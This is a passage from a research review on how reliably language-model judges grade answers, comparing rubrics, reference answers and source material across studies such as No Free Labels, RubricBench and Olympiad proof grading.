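When the judge erred, it usually found no difference between the answers and rarely preferred the wrong one. Making the rubric specific to the question gained 2.6 percentage points over the generic one, and looking things up added another 7.8. This resembles the made-up figures for the unfamiliar drug, where narrowing the criterion helped a little and stating the dose helped much more. The comparison isn't clean, though, because different models wrote the two question-specific rubrics.

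Even the best rubric left 62% of the pairs tied, either because no criterion mentioned the altered fact or because the judge gave both answers the same verdict on it.

### The same criteria in one prompt or many

Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) reached a seemingly opposite conclusion about detail in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a report for the American research organization RAND. They recommend putting the whole rubric into one prompt and asking for one score. They compared this method with four more elaborate ones, using five judges (four OpenAI models and Claude 3.5 Haiku) on four sets of answers that people had already scored.

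Two of the elaborate methods split the rubric. With "list of items", the judge gets a separate request for each item in the experts' rubric, and a program adds up the points. With "criteria decomposition", OpenAI's o4-mini breaks a descriptive rubric into criteria and subcriteria, and an optimizer sets their weights using synthetic examples. The other two methods rewrite the prompt automatically, which often made the grading worse.

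The next table gives the average error as a share of the scoring scale, so lower is better. Each figure is the mean for the five judges.

| Answers | Whole rubric in one prompt | Rubric split up | Method of splitting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| School essays | 0.129 | 0.156 | Criteria decomposition |
| Replies to harmful requests | 0.119 | 0.257 | Criteria decomposition |
| Biology questions | 0.168 | 0.146 | List of items |
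| DNA-ordering tasks | 0.058 | 0.092 | List of items |

Splitting did worse on three of the four sets. The exception was the biology set, which is probably the best test of specialist knowledge. It has 48 questions, each with its own list of 1 to 22 one-point items, and three biologists with doctorates graded the answers. Grading item by item helped the three weaker judges and slightly hurt GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o. Claude 3.5 Haiku improved most, with its error falling from 0.263 to 0.155.

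The error on these questions ranged from 0.120 to 0.263 across judges with the whole rubric in one prompt, but only from 0.136 to 0.155 with one item per prompt. Most of the individual differences are within the margin of error for 48 questions, but the narrower range suggests that the choice of judge matters less when items are graded separately.

Even the "simple" method used a fine-grained rubric, so the comparison isn't evidence for coarse criteria. Three research assistants who had taken only introductory college biology also graded the answers with these rubrics. Their average error was 0.187, compared with 0.120 for GPT-4.1 with the whole rubric, and the difference wasn't statistically significant once Dev and colleagues controlled for the individual graders. The assistants presumably came close to the biologists because the rubric items told them what to look for.

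Criteria decomposition never ran on either biology set. It failed worst on the replies to harmful requests, where the true score was how many of three people thought the reply carried out the request. Whether a reply did so is close to a yes-or-no question, but a weighted average of nine subcriteria will often fall in the middle of the scale.

The RAND results are compatible with Dhole's because the two teams changed different things. Dhole replaced five general qualities with the particular advice that physicians wanted for one patient. RAND's list-of-items method kept the experts' items and changed only whether the judge saw them together. Decomposition produced new wording, but o4-mini derived it from a general rubric, so it added no facts about the particular question. Physicians' detailed criteria can therefore help a judge a lot even when splitting up an existing rubric doesn't help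 at all.

*Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) varies a rubric's content and presentation separately, using some reports that are correct and others with known flaws. With six hand-written checks, a Claude Sonnet judge passed 96% of the correct reports when the checks formed a list, 98% when they formed a paragraph, and 96% when it scored each check from 1 to 5. It caught every flaw in all three formats. With twelve model-written checks, it also caught every flaw but passed only 4% to 8% of the correct reports, with little difference between formats. With no criteria, the judges passed every correct report, but they also passed 75% to 100% of those with a missing finding, because they had not been told to check for completeness.

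The model-written checks made the judge too strict, and adding more tended to make it stricter. A report's chance of passing was close to the product of its chances of passing each check. If each of twelve checks wrongly fails 23% of correct reports, about 4% of correct reports pass all twelve.

### Rubrics by people and by models

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RubricBench*, compared human-written and model-written rubrics on 1,147 pairs of answers to requests about coding, science, safety and general topics. The researchers favored pairs that would mislead a careless judge, for example because the worse answer was longer, better formatted or more confident. Annotators who hadn't seen the answers wrote 2 to 10 yes/no criteria for each request. Each judge chose between the two answers with no rubric, with a rubric it had written, and with the annotators' rubric.

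| Judge | No rubric | Own rubric | Human rubric |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0% | 56.4% | 84.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.4% | 58.0% | 85.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% |

Human rubrics raised accuracy by 22 to 28 percentage points over the judges' own rubrics. GPT-4o-mini, an old and small model, did better with a human rubric than Gemini 3 Pro did with its own. Gemini 3 Flash reached 75% accuracy with two human criteria per request and 85% with eight. Generating more rubrics with a model, or revising them repeatedly, made almost no difference. Zhang and colleagues also checked five methods of generating rubrics. The methods recovered only 26% to 54% of the human criteria, and more than half of the criteria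 they produced matched nothing in the human rubric.

Some of the missing criteria depend on technical knowledge. One user asks for Java code that converts any SQL query to MongoDB. The human author realized this isn't feasible and required the answer to say so, while the model's rubric required particular code libraries. Other omissions have little to do with expertise. Another user asks what the savings will be on 120,000 over 30 years without giving an interest rate. The human rubric rewards asking for the rate, whereas the model's gives credit for a calculation that assumes 3%. Human rubrics made the biggest difference on safety, where accuracy rose from 25–39% to around 90%, and there the annotators mainly supplied a policy on what to refuse.

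The gap may be a little inflated, because people also chose the better answer in each pair, and they probably share priorities with the people who wrote the rubrics.

Shen and colleagues found that a model-written rubric can be worse than none. They used 350 pairs from JudgeBench, a set of hard questions on general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B each wrote rubrics and then judged with them.

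| Rubric | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 405B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 55.6% | 57.4% |
| Written from the question alone | 42.9% | 41.5% |
| Written after seeing eight sample answers | 66.8% | 56.0% |
| Also split and filtered, equal weights | 70.0% | 61.1% |
| Also split and filtered, weights adjusted for overlap | 73.3% | 64.8% |

Rubrics written from the question alone did worse than guessing. Ties may be part of the reason. In this method, a judge prefers one answer over another only if its score is strictly higher, and criteria that any competent answer would meet don't separate two competent answers.

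Sample answers helped GPT-4o a great deal, and their source mattered. Half came from GPT-4o and half from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model. The best version's accuracy fell from 73.3% to 62.3% when all the samples came from GPT-4o, but only to 72.4% when they all came from Gemini. Shen and colleagues credit exposure to different styles of reasoning. Gemini's answers may also have contained facts and solutions that GPT-4o couldn't have produced but copied into the criteria. In that case, much of the knowledge in the rubric came from a third model.

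### Mistakes that remain with human rubrics

Even with human rubrics, most of the judges in *RubricBench* chose the wrong answer in 15% to 18% of pairs. Few of Zhang and colleagues' examples depend on knowledge of the subject. In one case, the rubric required a complete piece of code that the user could paste into a program. The judge noted that one answer failed this requirement but chose it anyway because it explained the problem better. In another, the rubric required a real NFL quarterback and a screenplay format. The judge picked a screenplay about an invented quarterback because it met four of the five criteria.

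On a question about hydration, both answers met every criterion, and the judge broke the tie with a standard of its own. On a SQL conversion task, it preferred code that compiled, even though the part meant to do the conversion contained only comments.

Stating more facts in the criteria wouldn't have prevented most of these mistakes. Zhang and colleagues suggest weighting criteria explicitly or marking some as mandatory.

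### Reusable medical criteria

Physicians are expensive, so in *Health-SCORE*, Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues (2026) tried to reuse the criteria that physicians had written for HealthBench. They took the criteria for tasks that involve health data, such as writing clinical notes or interpreting lab results, grouped similar ones by computer, and tidied the groups by hand to produce 29 general criteria. For each new question, a model rates the relevance of every general criterion from 1 to 5 and keeps those that score highly, about 11.5 on average.

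Some criteria still work after being generalized. A ban on inventing a particular lab result becomes a ban on inventing any clinical information, and the judge can still apply it by comparing the answer with the question. Criteria about diagnosis and treatment lose the specific medical facts they contained. One of the 29 asks for "the correct differential diagnoses", and another for an alternative drug "with appropriate dosage" if the patient has abnormal organ function. At least 13 of the 29 are ungrounded. Another requires combination therapy, which is right for some diseases and wrong for others, so the model that selects the criteria needs knowledge of which diseases call for it.

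Yang and colleagues used the reusable criteria as training rewards and as instructions in the answering model's prompt, then had GPT-4.1 grade the resulting answers against the physicians' original criteria. On health data tasks, models trained on the reusable criteria did about as well as models trained on the physicians' own, and better than models trained on the five fixed axes or on rubrics that GPT-4.1 wrote from the question. The experiments didn't measure how accurately judges grade with the reusable criteria.

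Including only the relevant criteria in GPT-5's prompt, rather than all 29, raised its score on these tasks from 0.486 to 0.597. Ungrounded criteria can apparently still be useful in training, perhaps because a reward only has to favor better answers on average. Yang and colleagues provide no evidence that such criteria would catch a particular wrong dose.

### Looking up the facts

Chen and colleagues build rubrics using facts retrieved from outside the model. Llama 3.3 70B first turns the user's question into three to five searches of sites such as the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the British National Formulary. It condenses the top five results and breaks them into single facts. In parallel, it infers from the conversation what the user needs, including what tone to take and what information is missing. It then drafts a rubric, checks the draft against the facts, and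 fills any gaps.

On 254 HealthBench conversations, these rubrics covered 50.2% of the points in the physicians' criteria, compared with 40.8% for rubrics GPT-4o wrote from the question alone and 4.2% for the generic rubric. The advantage was smaller on a Chinese test based on clinical records, at 31.9% against 28.8%.

Chen and colleagues also removed one step at a time. Removing the analysis of the user's needs lowered coverage most, from 41.2% to 26.6% in this experiment, but the share of near-identical pairs in which the judge preferred the right answer fell only from 51.4% to 47.9%. Removing the step that plans the searches lowered coverage by only 3 points, but the share of pairs judged correctly fell to 43.6%. Removing the final check against the facts had a similar effect. These percentages are consistent with a sample of about 140 pairs, so the differences amount to between 5 and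 11 pairs and could partly be chance. Still, they suggest that coverage of physicians' criteria doesn't reliably indicate whether a rubric catches factual errors, since many of those criteria concern communication and context.

Access to sources doesn't guarantee that the facts end up in the rubric. In one example, a 74-year-old user with mild heart trouble asks how many more years to expect. The retrieval-based rubric has 15 criteria, most of them about asking for more information, explaining risks, and tone, and none gives a figure for life expectancy. If an answer quoted a false statistic, the judge would have to recall the correct number to apply the 5-point penalty for "inaccurate or misleading information".

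The same team tested how useful the rubrics were for improving weak answers. One model used a rubric to list changes to an answer, and a second model made only those changes. GPT-4o's rubrics raised the average score from 59.0 to 65.7, only slightly more than the 64.4 reached when a model criticized the answers without a rubric. The retrieval-based rubrics raised it to 68.2, and the physicians' rubrics to 74.1.

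Hindsight is another source of facts. In *CLR-voyance* (2026), the model that writes criteria for a hospital case is told what later happened to the patient. It is instructed to use this only as a reference and never to mention it in the rubric, since no clinician could have known it at the time.

### When the rubric's writer lacks the facts

In one of Dhole's examples, a user in labor at a small rural health post with no surgical unit asks what to do if there are complications. The physicians' rubric awards 7 points for advice on cord prolapse, in which the umbilical cord comes out before the baby. The answer should tell the user to raise her hips and not to push the cord back in. An answer that recommended pushing it back in would lose those 7 points, but none of the ten criteria that Qwen3-14B wrote from the question alone mentions the cord.

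Dhole's remedy was to show the model physicians' rubrics for similar questions first. The new rubric was more specific about danger signs and transport, but still didn't mention the cord. Rubrics for other questions can show a model what physicians care about, but they supply a particular fact only if one of them includes it.

Qwen's first rubric also has a fault that anyone could spot. Five of its criteria describe good behavior, such as avoiding a definitive diagnosis, but carry negative points. The penalties and rewards each add up to 17 points, so an answer that did everything right would score 0. If this fault was common, it would help explain why physicians' answers averaged −0.035 under Qwen's rubrics and 0.366 under the physicians' own. Twenty randomly chosen example rubrics raised the average to 0.397 but improved the rank correlation with the physicians' scores only from 0.43 to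 0.47, so they had mostly taught the model how to write a rubric. Examples from similar questions raised the correlation to 0.55.

The physicians' rubric for the labor question has a flaw. A response gains 7 points for saying that light pressure may help in prolonged labor, but loses 10 for advising light abdominal pressure to stimulate contractions.

A model that writes a criterion without knowing the relevant fact may leave the fact out, so the judge still has to know it, or may state it wrongly. For the unfamiliar drug discussed earlier, the model recalls the right dose 20% of the time. When it judged answers using the criterion "Gives the correct dose", it separated right and wrong answers by 3% of the total score. Suppose the model writes its best guess at the dose into the criterion, and the judge applies the criterion as written. The criterion is right in one case out of five, and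 the gap is then 17%. In the other four, the judge usually fails the right answer. It usually fails the wrong answer too, which makes the gap zero. But if the wrong answer contains the same mistake as the criterion, the gap is −17%, meaning the wrong answer scores higher than the right one.

If the criterion and the wrong answer share a mistake in a quarter of those cases, the average gap is

0.2 × 17% − 0.8 × 0.25 × 17% = 0

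so the rubric is useless on this point, although its criterion looks perfectly self-contained. Shared mistakes are especially likely when the same model writes the rubric and the answers. If the writer looks the dose up and gets it right 90% of the time, the average gap is about 15%.

A wrong criterion in a question's rubric biases every answer's grade in the same direction, so grading more answers or adding more judges won't average out the error.

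## Experiments with questions the judge cannot answer

The experiments above changed the rubric without measuring what the judge already knew. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) measured this by having five judge models answer 200 questions and also grade other models' answers to them. When given no reference answer, the judges agreed with human experts much better on questions the judges had answered correctly themselves. This is the most direct evidence that judging correctness depends on knowing the answer.

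### How the study worked

Analysts at a financial services company wrote 160 questions about business and finance, each with a worked answer, which took about an hour per question. Krumdick and colleagues added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, a widely used test whose reference answers came from GPT-4. They found that 15 of those 40 references had a wrong result or invalid reasoning. One made a sign error and gave the area of the triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3) as 0 instead of 3. The team corrected the references before using them.

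Six models each answered all 200 questions, producing 1,200 answers. Three people graded each answer against the reference and marked it incorrect if any part was wrong. The team dropped the 14% of answers on which the graders reached no clear verdict.

Five of the six models then acted as judges. They graded each answer with no reference, with their own answer as the reference, and with the human-written reference. A judge counted as able to answer a question if the human graders had marked its own answer correct. GPT-4o could answer 68% of the finance questions, and the weakest judge, Yi 1.5 34B, could answer 36%.

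### A lease question

In one of the finance questions, Abigail leases telephones for her sales staff for two years from April 1, 2023. She pays $3,000 at the start, $9,000 on March 31, 2024, and $9,000 on March 31, 2025. The model must show how the lease affects her accounts for 2023 under IFRS 16, the international accounting standard for leases.

IFRS 16 usually puts a lease on the balance sheet as an asset and a debt. It permits a simpler treatment if the lease lasts 12 months or less or if the item has a low value, and it lists telephones as an example of a low-value item. The reference answer therefore spreads the total cost evenly over the lease:

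- Expense per year: (3,000 + 9,000 + 9,000) ÷ 2 = $10,500
- Expense for nine months of 2023: 10,500 × 9/12 = $7,875
- Amount owed but not yet paid: 7,875 − 3,000 = $4,875

Suppose a model's answer puts the lease on the balance sheet on the grounds that two years is too long for the simpler treatment. A judge that recalls the 12-month rule but not the low-value rule may well pass this expert-sounding answer. A judge with the reference only has to look for $7,875 and $4,875.

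The simpler treatment is optional, so an answer that used the full treatment wouldn't be wrong in principle, although the question doesn't give the interest rate needed to calculate it. The human graders would still have had to fail that answer, because their instructions were to grade as if the reference were right.

### Agreement with and without a reference

The table gives each judge's kappa with the human graders. "Own" means that the judge used its own answer as the reference.

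| Judge | Knew the question? | Single answers: none | Own | Human | Pairs: none | Own | Human |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | Yes | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| | No | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Yes | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| | No | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.69 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi-4 | Yes | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
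| | No | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.56 | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Yes | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| | No | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | Yes | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.77 |
| | No | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.65 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.56 |

On single answers, the human reference raised GPT-4o's kappa from 0.46 to 0.59 for questions it could answer, and from 0.16 to 0.81 for questions it could not. The last two figures have margins of error of about 0.14, far smaller than the difference between them. With a reworded prompt, the reference raised kappa from 0.10 to 0.67 for the questions GPT-4o could not answer.

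GPT-4o with a reference had a higher kappa on questions it had got wrong (0.81) than on those it had got right (0.59). This is probably because most answers to an easy question are correct, and kappa falls when most verdicts are the same. The F1 scores are almost equal, at 0.84 and 0.86. Comparisons are therefore safest along a row of the table, where the answers stay the same and only the reference changes.

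Part of the improvement comes from the human graders using the same reference as the judges. But graders and judges also shared a reference on questions the judge could answer, where it raised GPT-4o's F1 only from 0.83 to 0.86, compared with a rise from 0.34 to 0.84 on questions the judge could not answer.

Each pair contains one correct and one incorrect answer to the same question. The judge saw every pair in both orders, and a change of choice counted as a tie. A judge can't do well by guessing which questions are hard, so the pairs are a cleaner test of whether it can tell a right answer from a wrong one. Without a reference, GPT-4o's kappa was 0.78 on questions it could answer and 0.30 on the others. Phi-4's fell from 0.67 to slightly below chance.

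A reference also mattered more than the judge's size. Across all single answers, Qwen 2.5 7B with a human reference had a kappa of 0.63, compared with 0.47 for the much larger GPT-4o without one.

### The judge's own answers and wrong references

Using its own answer as the reference helped GPT-4o on pairs where that answer was right, but lowered its kappa from 0.30 to 0.16 on pairs where the answer was wrong. Writing out a solution before grading doesn't give the judge knowledge it lacks, and can lead it to grade against a wrong answer.

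The judges also passed wrong answers more often when they had written the answers themselves. The difference was largest when they had no reference or used one they had written. Researchers usually call this self-preference, but some of it may come from the judge not knowing the right answer. A judge's own wrong answers are all to questions it got wrong, so it is likely to repeat the mistake when it checks them. The human reference reduced these false passes. Similarly, Badshah and Sajjad found in *Reference-Guided Verdict* (2024) that models that had answered a question wrongly still graded answers to it accurately when given a reference, and showed no significant preference for their own answers.

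Krumdick and colleagues tested bad references by editing the human-written ones to reach a wrong result while keeping their style. They used only questions that GPT-4o could answer, and combined the verdicts of all five judges.

| Reference | Kappa |
| --- | --- |
| Human-written | 0.69 |
| Written by GPT-4o, verified by people | 0.61 |
| For a different question | 0.50 |
| None | 0.46 |
| Edited to be wrong | 0.21 |

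A slightly wrong reference was much worse than none, while an irrelevant one did no harm. The small gap between the first two rows suggests that people can let a model draft the reference if they check it.

Judges given a wrong reference still passed some correct answers. Most of these verdicts came from reasoning errors, such as stating that the answer agreed with the reference when it didn't. But GPT-4o sometimes overruled the reference. In one case the altered reference had swapped the definitions of an annuity and an individual retirement account. GPT-4o pointed this out and passed the correct answer, even though its prompt stated that the reference was always right. None of the other judges did this.

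### Judges from 2026

The models in *No Free Labels* all date from 2024. The April 2026 revision didn't add newer ones, because each new model would need another round of expert grading. Two later studies suggest that the problem persists, although neither repeats the original design exactly.

*LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer* (Kranti and Vajjala, 2026) reports experiments in three languages that first tested each judge's knowledge of the task, then varied whether the prompt included the reference answer and where it appeared. Without the reference answer, the judges tended to give credit for wrong answers. Adding it reversed up to 85% of the correct/incorrect verdicts in some settings, and the new verdicts generally matched a sample of human annotations.

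The other study, *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (Han, Zhou and Yuan, 2026), used a leading 2026 model as a judge. It had 755 questions about perovskite solar cells, an experimental type of solar cell. Many of the questions ask for a statistic, such as a median or a trend over several years. A program computed the right answers from 45,441 device records. Qwen3-14B answered every question under six setups, including no outside information, a text search, and access to the database. Only 20.4% of its 4,530 answers were right.

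| Judge | Kappa with key | Kappa without key | Right answers passed without key | Wrong answers passed without key |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.982 | 0.557 | 69% | 11% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.673 | 0.087 | 59% | 46% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.621 | 0.112 | 78% | 58% |

Again, small judges with the key did better than a large one without it. On questions about trends or comparisons between materials, Opus's kappa was close to chance without the key (0.09 or less) and at least 0.90 with it.

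Han and colleagues didn't have the judges answer the questions first, but no model is likely to remember the median of hundreds of measurements. A human specialist wouldn't know it either, so this is an extreme case in which the judge lacks data more than expertise. A question about lease accounting is closer to what people usually mean by domain knowledge.

Without the answer key, both Qwen judges ranked the setup with no outside information first of the six, although only 4.2% of its answers were right. Qwen3-14B, which had written those answers, passed 68% of the wrong ones. Qwen3-8B, which had not, passed 91% of them, so a judge favoring its own answers can't fully explain the high pass rates.

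Opus had a different weakness. It passed 47% of the wrong answers from the database setup, but only 6% to 11% of those from the text-search setups. A figure from a faulty database query probably looks just as plausible as one from a correct query.

### Judging as answering the question again

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Competence, Not Accuracy*, turn the link between answering and judging into a simple model. The judge has no key, so it works out its own answer and passes the candidate answer if the two match. Suppose that it solves the question with probability c, that there are k possible answers, and that its mistakes are spread evenly over the wrong ones. It then passes a right answer with probability h = c and a wrong one with probability f = (1 − c) ÷ (k − 1). The chance that it scores a right answer above a wrong one, counting ties as half, is

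½(1 + h − f)

With four options and c = 0.6, h is 0.60 and f is 0.13, so the chance is 73%. If the judge is guessing (c = 0.25), h and f are equal and it can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. If the judge and the answering model tend to make the same mistakes, f rises and the judge does worse than the formula predicts.

In their experiments, Claude Sonnet solved 27% of five-option research mathematics questions, where guessing would get 20%. As a judge, it scored right answers above wrong ones 49% of the time, compared with a predicted maximum of 54%. It solved 57% of factual questions and ranked 74% of pairs correctly, compared with a predicted maximum of 78%. One of the five comparisons exceeded the predicted maximum, with Claude Haiku reaching 79% on graduate science questions when the maximum was 69%. That figure combined easy and hard questions, which tends to inflate it,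 and Haiku may also solve questions better when it has an answer to look at.

The model is better at explaining when judges fail than how they fail. A judge that solved every open-ended question afresh would fail many right answers and pass very few wrong ones, because two independent mistakes rarely coincide. Opus 5.5 leaned towards this pattern on the solar cell questions. The Qwen judges passed about half of all answers, right or wrong, which suggests that they were grading how plausible an answer looked. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) found similar leniency when 12 judge models scored answers on a scale without a reference, with ratings bunched near the top. A judge that doesn't know the answer can therefore produce false passes or false fails, depending on how it grades instead.

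### Why overall agreement hides the failure

Without a reference, GPT-4o's kappa was 0.47 over all single answers but only 0.16 on the questions GPT-4o got wrong. The lower kappa is not apparent from the overall figure because those questions made up only about 30% of the test.

Differences in difficulty can also make a judge look better than it is. Suppose 80% of 70 answers to easy questions are right, but only 20% of 30 answers to hard questions are. A judge that passes every easy-question answer and fails every hard-question answer, without reading any of them, agrees with the experts 80% of the time. Its kappa is 0.56 overall but 0 within each group.

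Something like this may have happened with Yi 1.5 34B. Its overall kappa without a reference was 0.38, higher than its kappa on either the questions it could answer (0.23) or those it couldn't (0.18), although the pattern disappeared with the reworded prompt. Chen, Wei and colleagues measured the effect for Claude Sonnet on factual questions. Sonnet correctly ranked 86% of pairs of right and wrong answers when the pairs were drawn from across all questions, but 74% when both answers were to the same question.

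A plausible average score doesn't show that the judge graded individual answers correctly. Without the key, Opus 5.5 marked 23.0% of the solar cell answers correct, close to the true 20.4%, but it failed about 280 right answers and passed about 400 wrong ones.

### Better judges and harder questions

A current model would probably answer many of the finance questions that GPT-4o got wrong, and would need the reference less often to grade them. For routine work, such as checking a chatbot's answers to common questions, the share of questions the judge cannot answer should keep shrinking.

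Researchers replace a test once models get nearly everything right. A useful new test has to contain many questions that current models fail, and a judge from the same generation will tend to fail them too. Those questions are also the most useful for telling models apart. Judges can therefore improve every year and still be unable to answer about the same share of questions on the newest tests.

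A judge's published test scores are also a poor guide to which questions it can grade. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet scored 84% on a set of graduate science questions when they counted only the questions it finished answering, and 63% when they counted unfinished answers as failures. It scored 55% on a similar but newer test.

Judges with more knowledge may be less likely to follow a reference. Dongryeol Lee and colleagues (2026) replaced correct references with wrong ones and found that judges' scores became unreliable when the reference conflicted with what the judge had learned in training. Overruling a reference, like overruling a rigid criterion, helps when the reference is wrong, as 15 of the MT-Bench references were, and does harm when it is right.

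### From whole answers to single criteria

The judges in all these studies grade whole answers as right or wrong, so applying the findings to individual rubric criteria is an inference, though a natural one. For the lease question, judging a self-contained criterion such as "reports an expense of $7,875 for 2023" should be like grading with a reference, and judging an ungrounded one such as "applies IFRS 16 correctly" should be like grading without one.

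The size of the effect could be quite different, though. To grade the whole lease answer, a judge needs the rule, the list of low-value items and three calculations. To check only whether the answer chose the right treatment, it needs just the rule and the list, so it could apply that criterion even if it got the arithmetic wrong. Chen, Wei and colleagues exclude rubrics from their model for a related reason, since a rubric can supply a standard that doesn't depend on solving the question. A direct test, which none of these studies ran, would turn each criterion into a question for the judge and compare its verdicts on criteria whose questions it answered correctly with its verdicts on the rest.

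Unlike a set of criteria, a reference also gives the judge only one acceptable answer, or a short list of them. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (Feng, Zhang and Chen, 2026), a judge graded 624 short factual answers against lists of references. It wrongly passed 5 and wrongly failed 66, mostly because the lists were incomplete. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tested small models built to give quick verdicts. With a reference answer, most of them were about as accurate as Claude Opus on JudgeBench, where each question has one correct answer. But on tests of whether a response followed precise instructions, where many different responses can be correct, one of the small models was right 50% of the time with a checklist and 28% with a reference.

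## Experiments that give or withhold the answer key and sources

The judges in *No Free Labels* had either a complete reference answer or nothing. In practice, a judge may have a rubric, a reference answer, the source documents for that answer, or some combination. Several 2026 studies kept the judge and the answers being graded the same and removed these materials one at a time.

### Removing the criteria, then the official answer

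*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026) used 24 open-ended questions from Taiwan's national examinations. The questions cover eight subjects and call for short answers, essays and drawings. The models described their drawings in words. Two fairly cheap models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, answered every question at low, medium and high reasoning effort. These six configurations then graded all the answers three times.

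GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model, had already extracted the official answer from the examination boards' files, along with any criteria and their marks for each level of performance. Lin uses "rubric" to mean both the answer and the criteria, so the claim in the paper's title is about both.

When judges had all this material, the choice of judge model hardly affected the scores. Differences between answers explained 95.6% of the variation in scores, and differences between judges explained 0.2%. More reasoning effort improved Luna's own answers by up to 0.143 of full marks, but changed the marks a judge gave by at most 0.006. Six frontier configurations gave nearly the same marks as the cheap ones. Lin also had the judges grade a blank sheet, which always got zero, and a sheet of official answers, which averaged 0.990.

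Lin then removed grading material from 12 of the questions in two steps. Removing the criteria and levels changed the intraclass correlation (ICC) from 0.880 to 0.888 and raised scores by only 0.016 of full marks. Also removing the official answer lowered the ICC to 0.628 and raised scores by 0.074. Scores for the official answers fell to 0.957, so the judges had become more generous to ordinary answers and slightly less reliable on perfect ones. Reasoning effort also began to matter, as Luna's marks differed from the full-rubric consensus by an average of 0.143 at low effort and 0.114 at high effort.

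How much the spread between the six answers shrank depended on the question. Five of the 12 questions had answers of clearly different quality. Among these, the spread was 108% and 102% of its original size on a mathematics question and a civics question, which the judges could work out for themselves. It fell to between 30% and 36% where only the official answer could show which answers were right. The median for the five was 68%, so the contrast seems to rest on two questions of each kind, with one in between.

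A low ICC can mean that judges disagree more or that they have stopped telling the answers apart. Suppose judging errors have a standard deviation of 0.05 of full marks. If the answers' scores have a standard deviation of 0.22, the ICC is 0.22² ÷ (0.22² + 0.05²), or 0.95. If the judges give all the answers similar marks and the standard deviation of the scores falls to 0.043, the same errors produce an ICC of 0.43. Lin found this pattern on six other questions, for which the boards publish no criteria. The judges disagreed with one another about as much as usual, but the ICC was 0.466 because every answer got much the same mark. Most of those questions called for essays or other free writing, though, and the answers may really have been similar. According to *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, judges without a reference score generously because most responses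 look strong in isolation.

No human marked the answers, so the experiment measures consistency, not accuracy. The two removals involved only 12 questions and one round of grading. Three of the 12 questions were essays with no official answer, and the judges barely distinguished the six writers on them at any stage. The judges were cheap, but none was very small.

Lin also didn't test the remaining combination, criteria without the official answer. The results show that criteria add little once the judge has the answer. Criteria might still be able to replace the answer, since self-contained criteria state the parts of it that matter.

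### Where an answer key is not enough

A judge with a model answer may still not know how many marks to give. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026) had three frontier models grade 15 essay answers to Thai bar examination questions, given the question, the examiners' model answer and the official grading regulation. Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement corrected for chance, like kappa, but works for more than two graders, was 0.77.

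The regulation gives at most 1 mark out of 10 for a correct conclusion with unusable reasoning, but 2 to 4 for a wrong conclusion with good reasoning. A judge couldn't guess this rule from a model answer, and would need to be told it even if it knew Thai company law perfectly.

Some candidates reached the right conclusion about a company director's authority without citing Section 1023/1, the exception that decides the case. The model answer names that section, but the regulation doesn't specify how many marks to deduct for omitting it. Two examiners gave such answers 6 to 8 marks, while the third gave 1 or 2. Of 26 judge models, 22 gave marks in or near the majority's range, and none was consistently as strict as the third examiner. Disagreement on this question is the main reason the three examiners had an alpha of only 0.36. The judge models had a higher alpha because they shared one reading,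 which isn't necessarily the right one.

In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested weaker judges on a harder task. They planted errors in correct proofs for six problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, which produced 48 proofs worth 0 to 7 points. Fourteen models graded them with and without the official solution and marking scheme. They measured agreement using a version of kappa that penalizes large differences in grade more than small ones.

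The extra material raised kappa by only 0.06 on average. The best model reached 0.53 without it, and no model reached 0.70 with it, while two experts agreed with each other at 0.76. Matching an answer to the official solution may be less useful for proofs, because a flawed proof can resemble that solution almost everywhere. The grader has to see that one step fails and work out which later steps still deserve credit.

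Some small models, including GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-8B, did worse with the solution than without it. They often couldn't follow it and made up content instead. So Lin's finding that cheap judges suffice doesn't hold below some level of ability, at least for long technical answers.

Training can teach a small model to use a key. Ospanov and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on synthetic graded proofs, some with the official material and some without. On other synthetic proofs, the model's kappa rose from 0.02 to 0.35 when it had the material, but only from 0.06 to 0.07 when it didn't. It apparently learned to compare a proof with a solution, but not to check a proof unaided.

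### Giving the judge the source

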